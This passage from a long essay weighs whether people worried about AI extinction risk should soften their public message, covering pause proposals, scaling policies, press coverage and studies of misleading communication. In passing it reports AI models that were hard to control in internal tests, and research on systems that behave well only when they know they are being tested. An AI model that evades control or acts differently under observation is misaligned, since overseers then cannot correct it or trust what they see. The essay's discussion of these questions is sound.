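Much of the apparent evasion was disagreement about which kind of pause was achievable. Karnofsky would have welcomed a global pause, but he feared that campaigning for one might produce a pause in only some countries, or a temporary ban on large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. When such a ban ended, developers could use those improvements all at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had paused. He thought an American law against training anything bigger than the existing models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because of the signal it would send. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

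Greenblatt gave rough numbers for the same idea, warning that he hadn't thought about them carefully:

| What happens | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| His overall estimate | 35% |
| An executive order in 2024 pauses scaling | 25% |
| A law in 2024 creates a good regulator that enforces something like scaling policies | 5% |
| Countries together halt all AI progress, hardware included, for over ten years | 3% |

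The figures partly reflect the conditions under which each event would happen, since a world that could agree on a global halt would probably be handling other things well too. Still, someone who believes them has good reason to campaign for the regulator, which removes 30 of the 35 percentage points of risk, compared with 32 for the global halt and only 10 for the executive order. That person wouldn't be hiding a belief that a halt is the only way to survive, because the figures they accept imply otherwise. But Greenblatt's table doesn't cover voluntary commitments by companies, and the 30-point reduction is for a regulator with the power to enforce the rules.

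Collman, on Leahy and Gabe's side, responded by asking what reason there was to think that a scaling policy would ever trigger a pause, and said everyone might die before it was clear that stopping was necessary. A commenter under Christiano's post called the tenfold reduction "wild" and thought that even a strong international treaty would only lower the risk from about 60% to about 50%, since making advanced AI safe might take far more work than a few years' delay would allow. Christiano replied that he was imagining international regulation, not voluntary promises, and that good rules would impose a much longer pause if the problem proved extremely hard. He thought clear signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe. He worried mainly about whether people would manage the danger once they saw it, and said he didn't know whether a long pause would be feasible even with that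 evidence.

None of this explains why supporters shouldn't mention their first choice, but Hubinger did give a reason. He thought climate scientists had helped by saying climate change was real, and that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. He was happy for everyone to state the risk, but he didn't want campaigners to demand that people also endorse a halt they didn't think was good policy.

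Collman replied that nobody has to endorse anything. A person can say that a global pause would solve the problem, but that they are campaigning for something else because they think it is more likely to work. He didn't want this on bumper stickers, but he did want it in every detailed policy proposal, because officials are unlikely to work towards a halt if they don't know that experts would ideally like one. This seems right, at least for documents as long as ARC's, where it would have taken a sentence or two. ARC Evals included a version of it in October.

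### What became of the policies

Even sympathetic readers in 2023 saw gaps in Anthropic's first policy. The company sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger protections required at higher levels, but it had not yet written the rules for level 4. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a discussion from that month, called the policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Mowshowitz thought such policies might lay the groundwork for something better or become an excuse for rapid and dangerous scaling.

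At the start of 2025, a commenter revisited Hubinger's post and said the plan looked worse. Hubinger had expected most companies to adopt good policies and governments then to impose them on the rest. The commenter thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would soon have a reasonable policy or that the United States would adopt lasting regulation, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet set out its requirements for level 4. He thought "pauses done right" roughly described policies that governments enforce, but not voluntary ones. Hubinger replied that government enforcement had been part of his plan all along.

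Hubinger later rejected a similar complaint as false. He said Anthropic's policy by then clearly specified the level 4 thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release and found it below them. However, the commenter had been asking what the stricter protections would be, and the thresholds only determine when they apply.

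### What the companies say in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that work on the risks can keep up. This proposal stopped short of the halt he had dismissed on the podcast in 2023. He still thought that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and said progress would "still seem fast". He dated his change of mind to the last few months. If that is accurate, the essay expressed a new belief rather than one he had been withholding.

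The timing still raises suspicion. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting the New York Times, noted that the essay came only days after an employee quit over safety. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies joined the call within two days.

Hubinger went further that month, writing on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". METR's escape clause would require a similar admission from a company that carried on regardless, though Hubinger was describing where things were heading and wrote in his own name.

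In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described them to Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would not have satisfied the 2023 outline in its bioweapons example, where a company that can't prevent misuse must also stop using the model internally.

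The companies didn't deny the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even against its own interests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

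The gap between what company heads say publicly and what their staff say privately is smaller than the one Leahy and Gabe described in 2023, when they alleged that many company heads privately wanted a stop but wouldn't say so. Some gap remains, since company heads talk about pacing, while some of the people who spoke to Mills said anonymously that they want training to end. It is unclear from Mills's report how many employees hold this view.

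Mills's report also complicates the idea that executives are hiding their fears. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, said senior people at Anthropic sounded calmer in the press than in private. Several employees in the report complained instead that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, in which case those executives may be saying what they believe.

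## Whether softening saves credibility or spends it

If executives do sound calmer in public than they feel, the most likely reason is that they want people to keep listening. Many of those who softened their messages about AI reasoned the same way. In their view, an adviser builds credibility over years by being useful and sounding sensible, and loses some with every remark that strikes listeners as bizarre. Telling a senator in 2016 that AI might kill everyone could have used up most of that credibility, leaving little to support a request the senator might have granted.

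Critics of softening think credibility depends mainly on whether listeners believe they are hearing what the speaker really thinks. On this view, a speaker loses little credibility by stating a strange opinion plainly and much more by holding it back, because listeners may sense that something is missing, as MIRI believes they do, or find out later.

The same listener can react in both ways, so it matters which loss is bigger and when it comes. Suppose a policy group loses one unit of credibility straight away if it sounds strange, and three units if officials discover it has been holding back its main fear. Suppose also that the chance of discovery is 10% a year. Over one year, the expected loss from keeping quiet is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 units, which is less than the one unit lost through candour. Over five years, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the expected loss is about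 1.2 units, which is more. The numbers are only illustrative, but by the same reasoning, someone who gives a single talk and a group that meets the same officials for years could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

### SB 1047

Nate Soares of MIRI and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its failure. By Soares's account, the earliest drafts had "the faintest of teeth", the legislature soon removed them, and the bill then passed but was vetoed. His friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a more watered-down version might have become law, which would mean that Soares's advice to write the extinction threat into the bill was completely wrong.

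Soares looked at national politicians' remarks about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that new rules would leave America "behind China in the race to lead AI innovation". J.D. Vance had said they would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have". Soares doesn't say that either man was talking about SB 1047. He took the remarks to show that politicians weren't thinking about extinction at all, and that they saw AI as an ordinary young industry in which established companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors.

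He called it "fishy" that people who said everyone was going to die would put forward a bill about annual reports. He thought it was natural to conclude that they probably didn't believe what they said. The mismatch might also make listeners wonder who profits from the bill.

Legislators have an innocent explanation for a small request, because they often ask for less than they want, as does the campaigner for a $15 minimum wage. Such a request probably looks suspicious only when its sponsors don't explain why it is small.

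The bill's failure can't settle the argument, because Soares and the friend could both explain it. The friend expected a bill to fail if it sounded too alarming, and Soares expected one to fail if its remedy was too small for the danger. Nobody knows how a milder or franker bill would have fared. Soares accepts that the episode "didn't actually discriminate" between their views.

Soares ran into the same difficulty elsewhere. When Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast, somewhat dismissively, how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was, some of Soares's friends thought it was a bad sign. Soares thought it was a good one, because Cruz was at least starting to think about the danger. They disagreed again when Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause if AI were getting out of control, since China might not pause too. Someone who counts a dismissive question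 as progress will rarely see evidence against candour, just as someone who can explain any defeat by saying the bill should have been milder will rarely see evidence against softening.

The friend was later surprised by how many prominent people endorsed Soares and Yudkowsky's book, but pointed out that candour working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

### What Politico reported

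Vance's complaint about incumbents is weak evidence against softening for another reason. People who spoke openly about extinction met the same suspicion.

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023), Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known nonprofit that Bordelon said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the year before. The Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

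Some of the details looked secretive. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had emailed contacts a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". He told them about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, and RAND said he made the request because the plan wasn't final. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, wording that no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the programme. The document had also said candidates needn't share any particular worldview, and Horizon's director said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks.

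Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon, "It's all kind of hidden". David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Politico had revealed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

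Bordelon mostly exposed money and connections, so his article only resembles the discovery that critics of softening warn about. The people in it were trying to make extinction a higher priority. In September Alstott had testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Bordelon also found much of his material on Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own websites. Readers could evidently feel that someone had hidden information from them even when it was on a public web page, so people who point to old publications to show that they concealed nothing may not be believed.

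The article also showed how candour can backfire. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the network's concern with speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that licensing would entrench a few leading companies. Politico published a second article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, around the end of the year. In it, one biosecurity researcher, who wouldn't be named for fear of upsetting funders, described "an epic infiltration", and another called effective altruism a cult. Roel Dobbe, who studies systems safety at Delft, said he no longer wanted to call his work "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now". Dobbe was a critic of the network, so other people had given the term the reputation he wanted to avoid.

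Representative Ted Lieu's reaction is the most useful for comparing candour with softening. He wasn't sure that AI posed the earth-shaking threats he kept hearing about, and he wondered why the same groups never pressed him about bias in facial recognition. But of the people in the industry who talked about existential threats, he said, "I believe that they believe what they're saying". They hadn't persuaded him, but he thought they were sincere. An adviser who opened with facial recognition would have given Lieu more of what he was asking for, but would have risked that reputation for sincerity if the topic was only a way to bring up something else.

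There is little evidence that the coverage did much practical damage. RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. Some members of Congress were worried about its ties, but when the second article appeared it was still being considered for a federal grant for AI safety research. By the spring of 2024 several lawmakers had become less receptive to warnings about advanced AI, but the articles may have had little to do with that. IBM, Meta and others had been lobbying them for months, arguing among other things that strict rules would let China overtake America.

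### The charge that extinction talk serves the industry

Some critics think the AI industry itself chose to make extinction the subject. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making in Europe. He compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argued that AI executives use a new tactic, drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that present ones look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it.

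His evidence is mainly about timing. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Musk and other executives then called for a moratorium on new models, and none of them observed it. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction that company heads had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules the companies had drawn up in the United States, and some months after that she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

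This is a weak account of motive. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret meeting and thinks executives more likely saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead. Legg had been voicing the fear since 2011 and Altman since 2015, long before the AI Act. But von der Leyen's speech is a fair example of a politician accepting the danger of extinction and still settling for voluntary promises.

Sincere people can also want rules that happen to suit the biggest companies. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that many effective altruists think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". A senator who hears someone ask for licences can't easily tell whether that person is afraid of AI or of competition. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that such rules would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most, since smaller developers build less dangerous systems.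 A co-founder of Anthropic had also opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Neither answer satisfied the critics Politico interviewed.

Candour about extinction therefore gives little protection to a speaker who has ties to AI companies and asks for something those companies could accept. A speaker who wants the companies to stop is much harder to accuse of protecting them. This supports part of what Soares said about SB 1047, that listeners judge a warning partly by the remedy proposed with it, but it gives less support to his belief that saying "extinction" would have removed the suspicion.

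### When people learn that someone misled them

Psychologists have tested how people react to someone who misled them with true statements, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls paltering. In the paper's face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land worth far more for commercial use than for housing. Each student asked a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, whether the land was for commercial development. Some buyers truthfully said it was, some lied, and some paltered with remarks like "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the students opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plans, then gave their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

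| What the buyer did | Lowest price the seller would take | Trust before the envelope | Rating of honesty after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | $53.6 million | 4.67 | 5.99 |
| Paltered | $46.5 million | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| Lied | $45.2 million | 4.82 | 2.32 |

Paltering worked about as well as lying, and it damaged the sellers' trust nearly as much once they knew. Trust fell by 1.85 points after a palter and 2.24 after a lie. A simpler online version with 155 people gave a similar result. Trust was 3.54 for an honest buyer, 2.54 for one who paltered and 2.18 for one who lied, which puts the palterer much closer to the liar than to the honest buyer. The gap between paltering and lying was small enough in both experiments to be due to chance, but it went in the same direction each time, so people may forgive a palter slightly more readily than a lie.

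People who palter don't expect to be judged this harshly. In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers, once they knew about the paltering, rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest also paltered. An adviser who carefully avoids saying anything false may expect officials to give them credit for that, but this evidence suggests the officials won't.

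People rate their own paltering as less ethical when it answers a direct question. Rogers and colleagues asked 255 people to imagine selling a car with a bad engine and saying something true but misleading about it. Participants rated their own ethics at 2.74 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.41 if the buyer hadn't. These are self-ratings, so they don't show how much a buyer would mind the difference.

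One of the five researchers, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, which records who collected the data for each study, three of her four co-authors say she collected data only for a pilot survey of executives, and the fourth says he doesn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

A larger worry is that these were negotiations over money, where the buyer gained what the seller lost. An adviser who keeps quiet about extinction usually believes that the official will benefit too, so an official who finds out may be less angry than someone who has sold land too cheaply. The researchers also made sure that every deception was discovered. The case for softening depends heavily on how often that happens in ordinary life, which they acknowledge they don't know.

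The table counts against critics who say that listeners sense evasion. Before the envelope, sellers trusted buyers who paltered no less than honest ones. The online chats offer weak evidence for the critics, since 15% of pairs failed to agree a price when the buyer was told to palter, compared with 2% when the buyer was told to be honest. But the difference was no longer significant when the researchers grouped buyers by what they had actually said.

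A study of vaccine messages suggests that people easily miss an omission. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people chose the most trustworthy of four messages that presented risk in different formats. If a vaccine cuts the chance of an illness from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, a message can describe that as a 50% reduction (relative risk) or a reduction of 1 in 100 (absolute risk), and the relative figure sounds far more impressive.

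- 28.3% chose a message that gave benefits and harms in absolute terms.
- 29.0% chose one that gave the benefit in relative terms and left out the harms.
- 23.6% chose one that gave only the benefit, in absolute terms.
- 19.1% chose one that gave the benefit in relative terms and the harms in absolute terms, which made the benefit look much bigger by comparison.

The last message did significantly worse than the first two, so people may have noticed something wrong with it. But the message that left out the harms did as well as the fully open one. Senators deal with persuaders for a living and may be harder to fool than the people in these studies. Still, there is much stronger evidence that softening reduces credibility when listeners discover it than that they can detect it on their own.

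### Admitting doubts and motives

Someone who is candid about extinction risk has to admit to being very unsure about it, and may worry that this will sound incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, people read a figure for unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming, either alone, with a range, or with a statement that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the report's writers was 4.55 for the figure alone, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the vague statement. In a test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, giving a range around the unemployment rate didn't reduce trust in the statisticians.

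Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues got much the same result from 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Giving a range may have slightly lowered their trust in the number but had no effect on their trust in its source.

On this evidence, a speaker would do better to say "I think there's a 10% to 20% chance" than "we can't entirely rule it out". However, all these figures described things that statisticians can measure. A probability of extinction is a forecast about something that has never happened, and people dislike uncertainty more when they have to make decisions about the future.

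Results on admitting motives are more mixed. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed 494 people a slide by an invented scientist, Dr Spence, about whether a chemical in plastics was harmful. On some slides, Spence stated a priority, either economic growth or public health. Readers then rated qualities such as his honesty and competence on a seven-point scale. Stating a priority for economic growth lowered his average rating by 0.75 points, and stating one for public health lowered it by 0.31. Even readers who put public health first rated him 0.63 points lower if he stated the same priority and then found the chemical harmful, but almost no lower if he found it safe. Perhaps they suspected that his priority had produced the finding of harm.

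Elliott and colleagues called their results exploratory and in need of replication. When Hicks and Lobato repeated the experiment for *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022), they found no evidence that disclosing values reduced trust in scientists or that shared values increased it.

The motive listeners attribute to the speaker may matter more. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney found in *Communicating climate science* (2012) that people trusted climate scientists more if they believed the scientists wanted to inform them rather than push them towards a particular action. This gives campaigners a reason to look as if they are only informing people. Campaigners who do that while trying to persuade are misleading listeners about their motive, and they have more to lose if listeners find out.

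Together, the experiments suggest that stating a motive at the start lowers ratings by between zero and three quarters of a point, while being caught paltering lowers them by between one and three points. The settings were too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. Someone who favours softening could still object that Dr Spence only admitted to caring about public health. He didn't tell anyone that they and their children might all die, and these experiments can't show how that would have affected his ratings.

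### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists argued about the same problem decades earlier. In 1989 Stephen Schneider, a prominent climate researcher, told *Discover* magazine that scientists faced a "double ethical bind". They had to include every doubt and caveat, but they also wanted to prevent a disaster, and for that they needed public support, which meant media coverage. To get it, he said, "we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements". He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

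Opponents quoted Schneider's remark for years, usually without its last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon misquoted him as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave too little time for both the caveats and the dangers, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means. His case is also a warning for candid people, because he had described a temptation openly to a journalist and seven years later was still defending himself against the charge that he had recommended it.

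Schneider's colleagues might leave out their doubts to sound more alarming. AI speakers who feared extinction had the opposite temptation, and left out their alarm to sound more sensible. In both cases, a speaker with little time omits the part of their view that would weaken the impression they want to make.

Schneider's first remedy was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as loaded dice. Greenhouse gases load the dice towards hotter summers, but no single hot summer proves that the dice are loaded. His second was to write editorials, articles and whole books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the scientist's fuller account of the risks and caveats. He also wanted scientists to keep the odds separate from the question of what to do, which depends on values. In a television discussion shortly before his death in 2010, he told a sceptical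 audience, "I don't take 10% risks with planetary life support system", and said that this was his personal view and that he always said so.

Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the ‘Double Ethical Bind’ of Climate Change*, doubted that Schneider had solved the problem. She argued that the bind applies only to scientists who set out to influence policy, and that their advocacy can backfire on them and on the policy. She thought his reliance on expert judgement and an elite consensus had left climate science vulnerable when Climategate, the 2009 leak of climate researchers' emails, damaged public trust. But people who soften their message about AI to get a law passed are already trying to influence policy, so they can't escape the bind by giving up advocacy.

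Schneider's second remedy would suit them well and take little effort. A researcher can give a talk entirely about robustness if they have also published their own estimate of the danger, in words an official could understand, and tell the audience where to find it.

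## Whom each message recruits

A talk about robustness persuades some listeners to work on robustness. A speaker who publishes their own estimate of the danger has been open with anyone who looks it up, but the estimate won't change the work those listeners chose. Critics of softening say that a field advertised this way will fill with people who care about reliable software, and that these people will eventually decide what the field works on, which could happen even if the talk deceived nobody.

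### How recruits could change a field

A student in 2017 who had heard that AI safety means making systems reliable might have had to choose between two projects. The first was to make image classifiers fail less often in fog. It had standard tests, earlier papers to build on and reviewers who could recognize progress. The second was to find out whether a system behaves well only when it can tell that people are testing it. There was no standard test for that, and some reviewers would call it speculation. A student who came for robustness would sensibly choose the first project. Ten years later the same person would be reviewing papers and supervising students, and a newcomer who said the field exists to prevent extinction would seem to them to be in the wrong field.

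An organisation's views can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 people who fear extinction start an organisation and hire 20 more each year, a quarter of whom share the fear. After two years half the staff share it (30 of 60), and after three years 44% do. The shift is faster if some founders dislike the change and leave.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that staff may also change after years among policy people. They may come to believe that unemployment matters as much as extinction, or start to want the status their new colleagues give, which rarely goes to people who worry about extinction. Or they may keep the original purpose but never act on it, because there is always more influence to gain first.

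Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the people who held the graver view damaged their own thinking by adapting it to machine learning. Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, gives the example of "goal misgeneralization", a term for a system learning a different goal from the one its makers had in mind. If developers train a system on a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, it may learn to get the coin or to go right, and both goals fit its training. The term suggests that one of these is the correct lesson and the system made a mistake. Ngo objects that "correct" generalisation isn't well defined, so putting the concern in machine-learning terms hid the hard part of the problem.

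He blames Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, for pushing researchers to engage with machine learning on its own terms, and he now thinks less of a paper he wrote for that purpose. He grants that machine learning researchers make alignment researchers more precise and better read. He is also unsure about "out-of-context reasoning", because putting that idea in machine learning's terms seems to have led to interesting experiments. His account is one participant's judgement of which research was promising, but it describes the loss of clarity that the critics predicted.

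### Useful work without the fear

A method that reveals when an AI system is deceiving its users works just as well if its inventor only wanted a publication. In a discussion of academic research groups, one participant said that a lot of work relevant to existential risk isn't motivated by it, and that some of this work is more relevant than research that is. He wanted the AI safety community to stop judging research by its motives. Another participant had spent about two hours reading academics' papers and could summarise their work, but struggled to work out why they were doing it.

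*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post written when the field still had few specialists, estimated that academics in neighbouring areas made a contribution of at least the same order of magnitude as that of effective altruists. Its author was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular figures.

A field that talks mainly about extinction may lose people who don't share that fear but could do useful work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) warns that this emphasis may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it from other directions. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* similarly argues for treating AI safety as a branch of ordinary systems safety, which would bring in engineers, social scientists and ethicists. It accepts extinction as a legitimate research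 topic but argues that it shouldn't be the only or most urgent reason for AI policy.

Recruits can also come to the graver view later. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, the professor who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction writes that the version of AI safety that entered mainstream machine learning was "sanitized", and that most researchers who took up alignment around 2020 weren't seriously engaged with existential risk. But he says that from 2021 more and more researchers, including professors who had been in the field as long as he had, came to him with serious worries about human extinction and asked what they should do.

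The sanitised version may not deserve the credit. He thinks these researchers became frightened because large language models worked so well. The years of respectable alignment research may have helped a little, since by then the worried professors had a colleague they could ask. Even so, he writes that a taboo on voicing such fears was holding back acceptance of the risk, and that people hinted at theirs to see how others would react.

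His account also offers another explanation for why the field changed. Companies needed language models to follow instructions, alignment methods helped with that, and the demand drew researchers into the field. If so, many of those researchers would have joined regardless of what the first generation said in its talks.

### Relabelling

The critics' best evidence comes from Hobbhahn, who defends softer openings. He talked to more than 100 academics and found that many asked how they could contribute but were more interested in making their existing topic sound like AI safety than in changing it much. He thought this was understandable, since doctoral students need publications and safety work could put their careers at risk. But he also noticed people who wanted credit for safety work without doing it, and who convinced themselves that their research was related. He admitted having done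 this himself, and advised pointing it out nicely whenever it came up.

Hobbhahn considered such relabelling a pitfall of his strategy of suggesting safety topics close to what each person already did. But Gates's interviews suggest that researchers are unlikely to take up topics much further from their own. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concluded that researchers asked about doing alignment work mostly considered whether they had the freedom to take on a related project, given what they thought alignment meant, which for some was ethics. Gates had explained the danger plainly, and these researchers still preferred to stay near their own subject. Hobbhahn's academics might therefore have relabelled their work even after a candid pitch.

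A reader of the results of Gates and Burns's pilot, which tested introductory texts on researchers, raised the same worry about such texts. Gentler introductions might persuade more people, he wrote, but those people might then work on topics that matter less for preventing extinction. Gates and Burns only asked researchers what they thought of the texts, so the pilot couldn't test this.

A more direct, though anecdotal, report concerns BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. A critic complained that the course's most digestible reading on risks covered discrimination, copyright, exploited workers, privacy, loneliness and faulty self-driving cars before it reached the dangers he thought were real. He had several times met people who were very impressive on paper and had finished the course, yet seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern at all. He understood the hope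 that such people would come to understand the risk after joining a good organisation, but said these graduates evidently hadn't done so yet.

### Safetywashing

Critics call it safetywashing when a whole company or government relabels its work in this way. A company that claims to be preventing extinction invites questions about how. A vaguer label such as "reliability" is easier to defend, because almost any improvement to a product makes it more reliable in some way.

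One critic saw safetywashing in the declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which promised to advance "Trust and Safety". He objected that the phrase put trust first, and that a company can win trust for a product that isn't safe. The risks that signatories said they would keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The summit's lead organiser had dismissed the earlier attention to catastrophe as "a bit of a science fiction moment". She evidently knew about the graver concern and rejected it, so it would be hard to blame her choice of subject on people who had avoided mentioning extinction out of politeness.

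Other critics think the worst safetywashing happens among people who do fear extinction. One commenter pointed out that effective altruists don't found synthetic virology companies to handle dangerous viruses more carefully than their competitors, yet many find the same reasoning persuasive when the company builds AI. He noted that many influential people in the movement have friends at AI companies or money invested in them.

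### Recruits who shared the fear

Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes how alignment researchers helped to speed up AI. Many of the people in this history were worried about where AI was heading. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that was not. John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", led colleagues in teaching a model to browse the web. Ngo, who was at OpenAI then, remembers him explaining that this counted as alignment work, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. According to Ngo, ChatGPT grew directly out of the project.

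Christiano disputes how much the training method mattered, and thinks ChatGPT would have had about the same effect if its makers had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with the raters' preferences. He isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he thinks the people involved often produced the opposite of what they said they wanted.

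This history counts against the selection argument, because candid messaging would have recruited these people too. Ngo mostly blames their habit of justifying almost any project by its supposed long-term consequences, and the community's reluctance to criticise powerful people in public. When he reread an old post that questioned this reluctance, he found that he had voted it down. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. If he is right, keeping quiet harmed the field by protecting insiders from criticism rather than by attracting outsiders who didn't understand its purpose.

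Another critic described in 2026 how people who start out worried about extinction can end up improving products. They reason that extinction is the most important problem, so alignment is the most important work, and that they should align today's models to learn how to align future ones. In practice they test models, attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them, which a company needs to do anyway before it can sell them. The critic compared this to a charity that worries about rogue self-driving cars and pays to make current ones safer, which leads people to buy more of them sooner.

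The critic thought the work was valuable and objected mainly to funding it as though companies would otherwise neglect it. This objection depends on how much testing companies would do unprompted, which the essay didn't try to measure. The same test can also serve both purposes, since a company that learns its model deceives people has found a fault in its product and possibly an early form of the larger problem.

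### Proposals to recruit openly

In 2022 two people inside effective altruism proposed recruiting openly on existential risk. They objected to a different indirect approach, in which the movement introduced newcomers to moral philosophy about future generations before telling them about the danger. In February Neel Nanda, then newly at Anthropic, published *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He argued that two claims were enough to justify most of what the movement wanted people to do: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought each further claim in a strange argument risked losing the listener, so he would drop the philosophy and spend ten minutes or more on these two claims.

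He called both beliefs "really weird" and thought newcomers were right to be sceptical at first. In the same essay, he said his own estimate for AI was probably 10% to 20%. A speaker who shared that estimate but used only the 1% figure would be understating their belief, and Soares would probably object to that too.

Claire Zabel, who led a team at Open Philanthropy that funded recruitment, wrote a similar memo that July and published it the next year. She suggested telling people that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people were being reckless with technology. She thought the existing approach was losing people who disliked philosophy or didn't see themselves as do-gooders. She also raised an honesty concern, saying it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific.

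The best evidence against her proposal was her own observation that relatively few people working full-time on these risks had come through existential risk alone, while a surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. But hardly anyone had tried the alternative, and she asked for a medium-sized shift and more experiments, not a complete change.

Others objected that a problem's importance isn't enough to justify a career, because a recruit also needs a plan that helps, and some well-meant work on AI makes the problem worse. Nanda himself saw a danger in teaching people the conclusion without the habit of comparing causes that led to it, because a movement built that way might miss the next important problem.

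Zabel's worry about honesty came up again after 80,000 Hours, the movement's main career-advice organisation, decided to concentrate on AI. Some people welcomed this as more transparent. They said that changes to AI careers had always, to some degree, been the main measure of success for the movement's recruiting programmes, and that organisers were now admitting it. If so, a student who joined a university group to find out how best to help others was in a programme whose organisers already hoped the answer would be a career in AI. An essay criticising the change replied that organisers had genuinely wanted people to do the most good, which for some recruits could have meant working on animal welfare. The same organiser could have wanted that and still hoped that students would choose AI, but students could reasonably have expected to be told so.

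### Where recruits ended up

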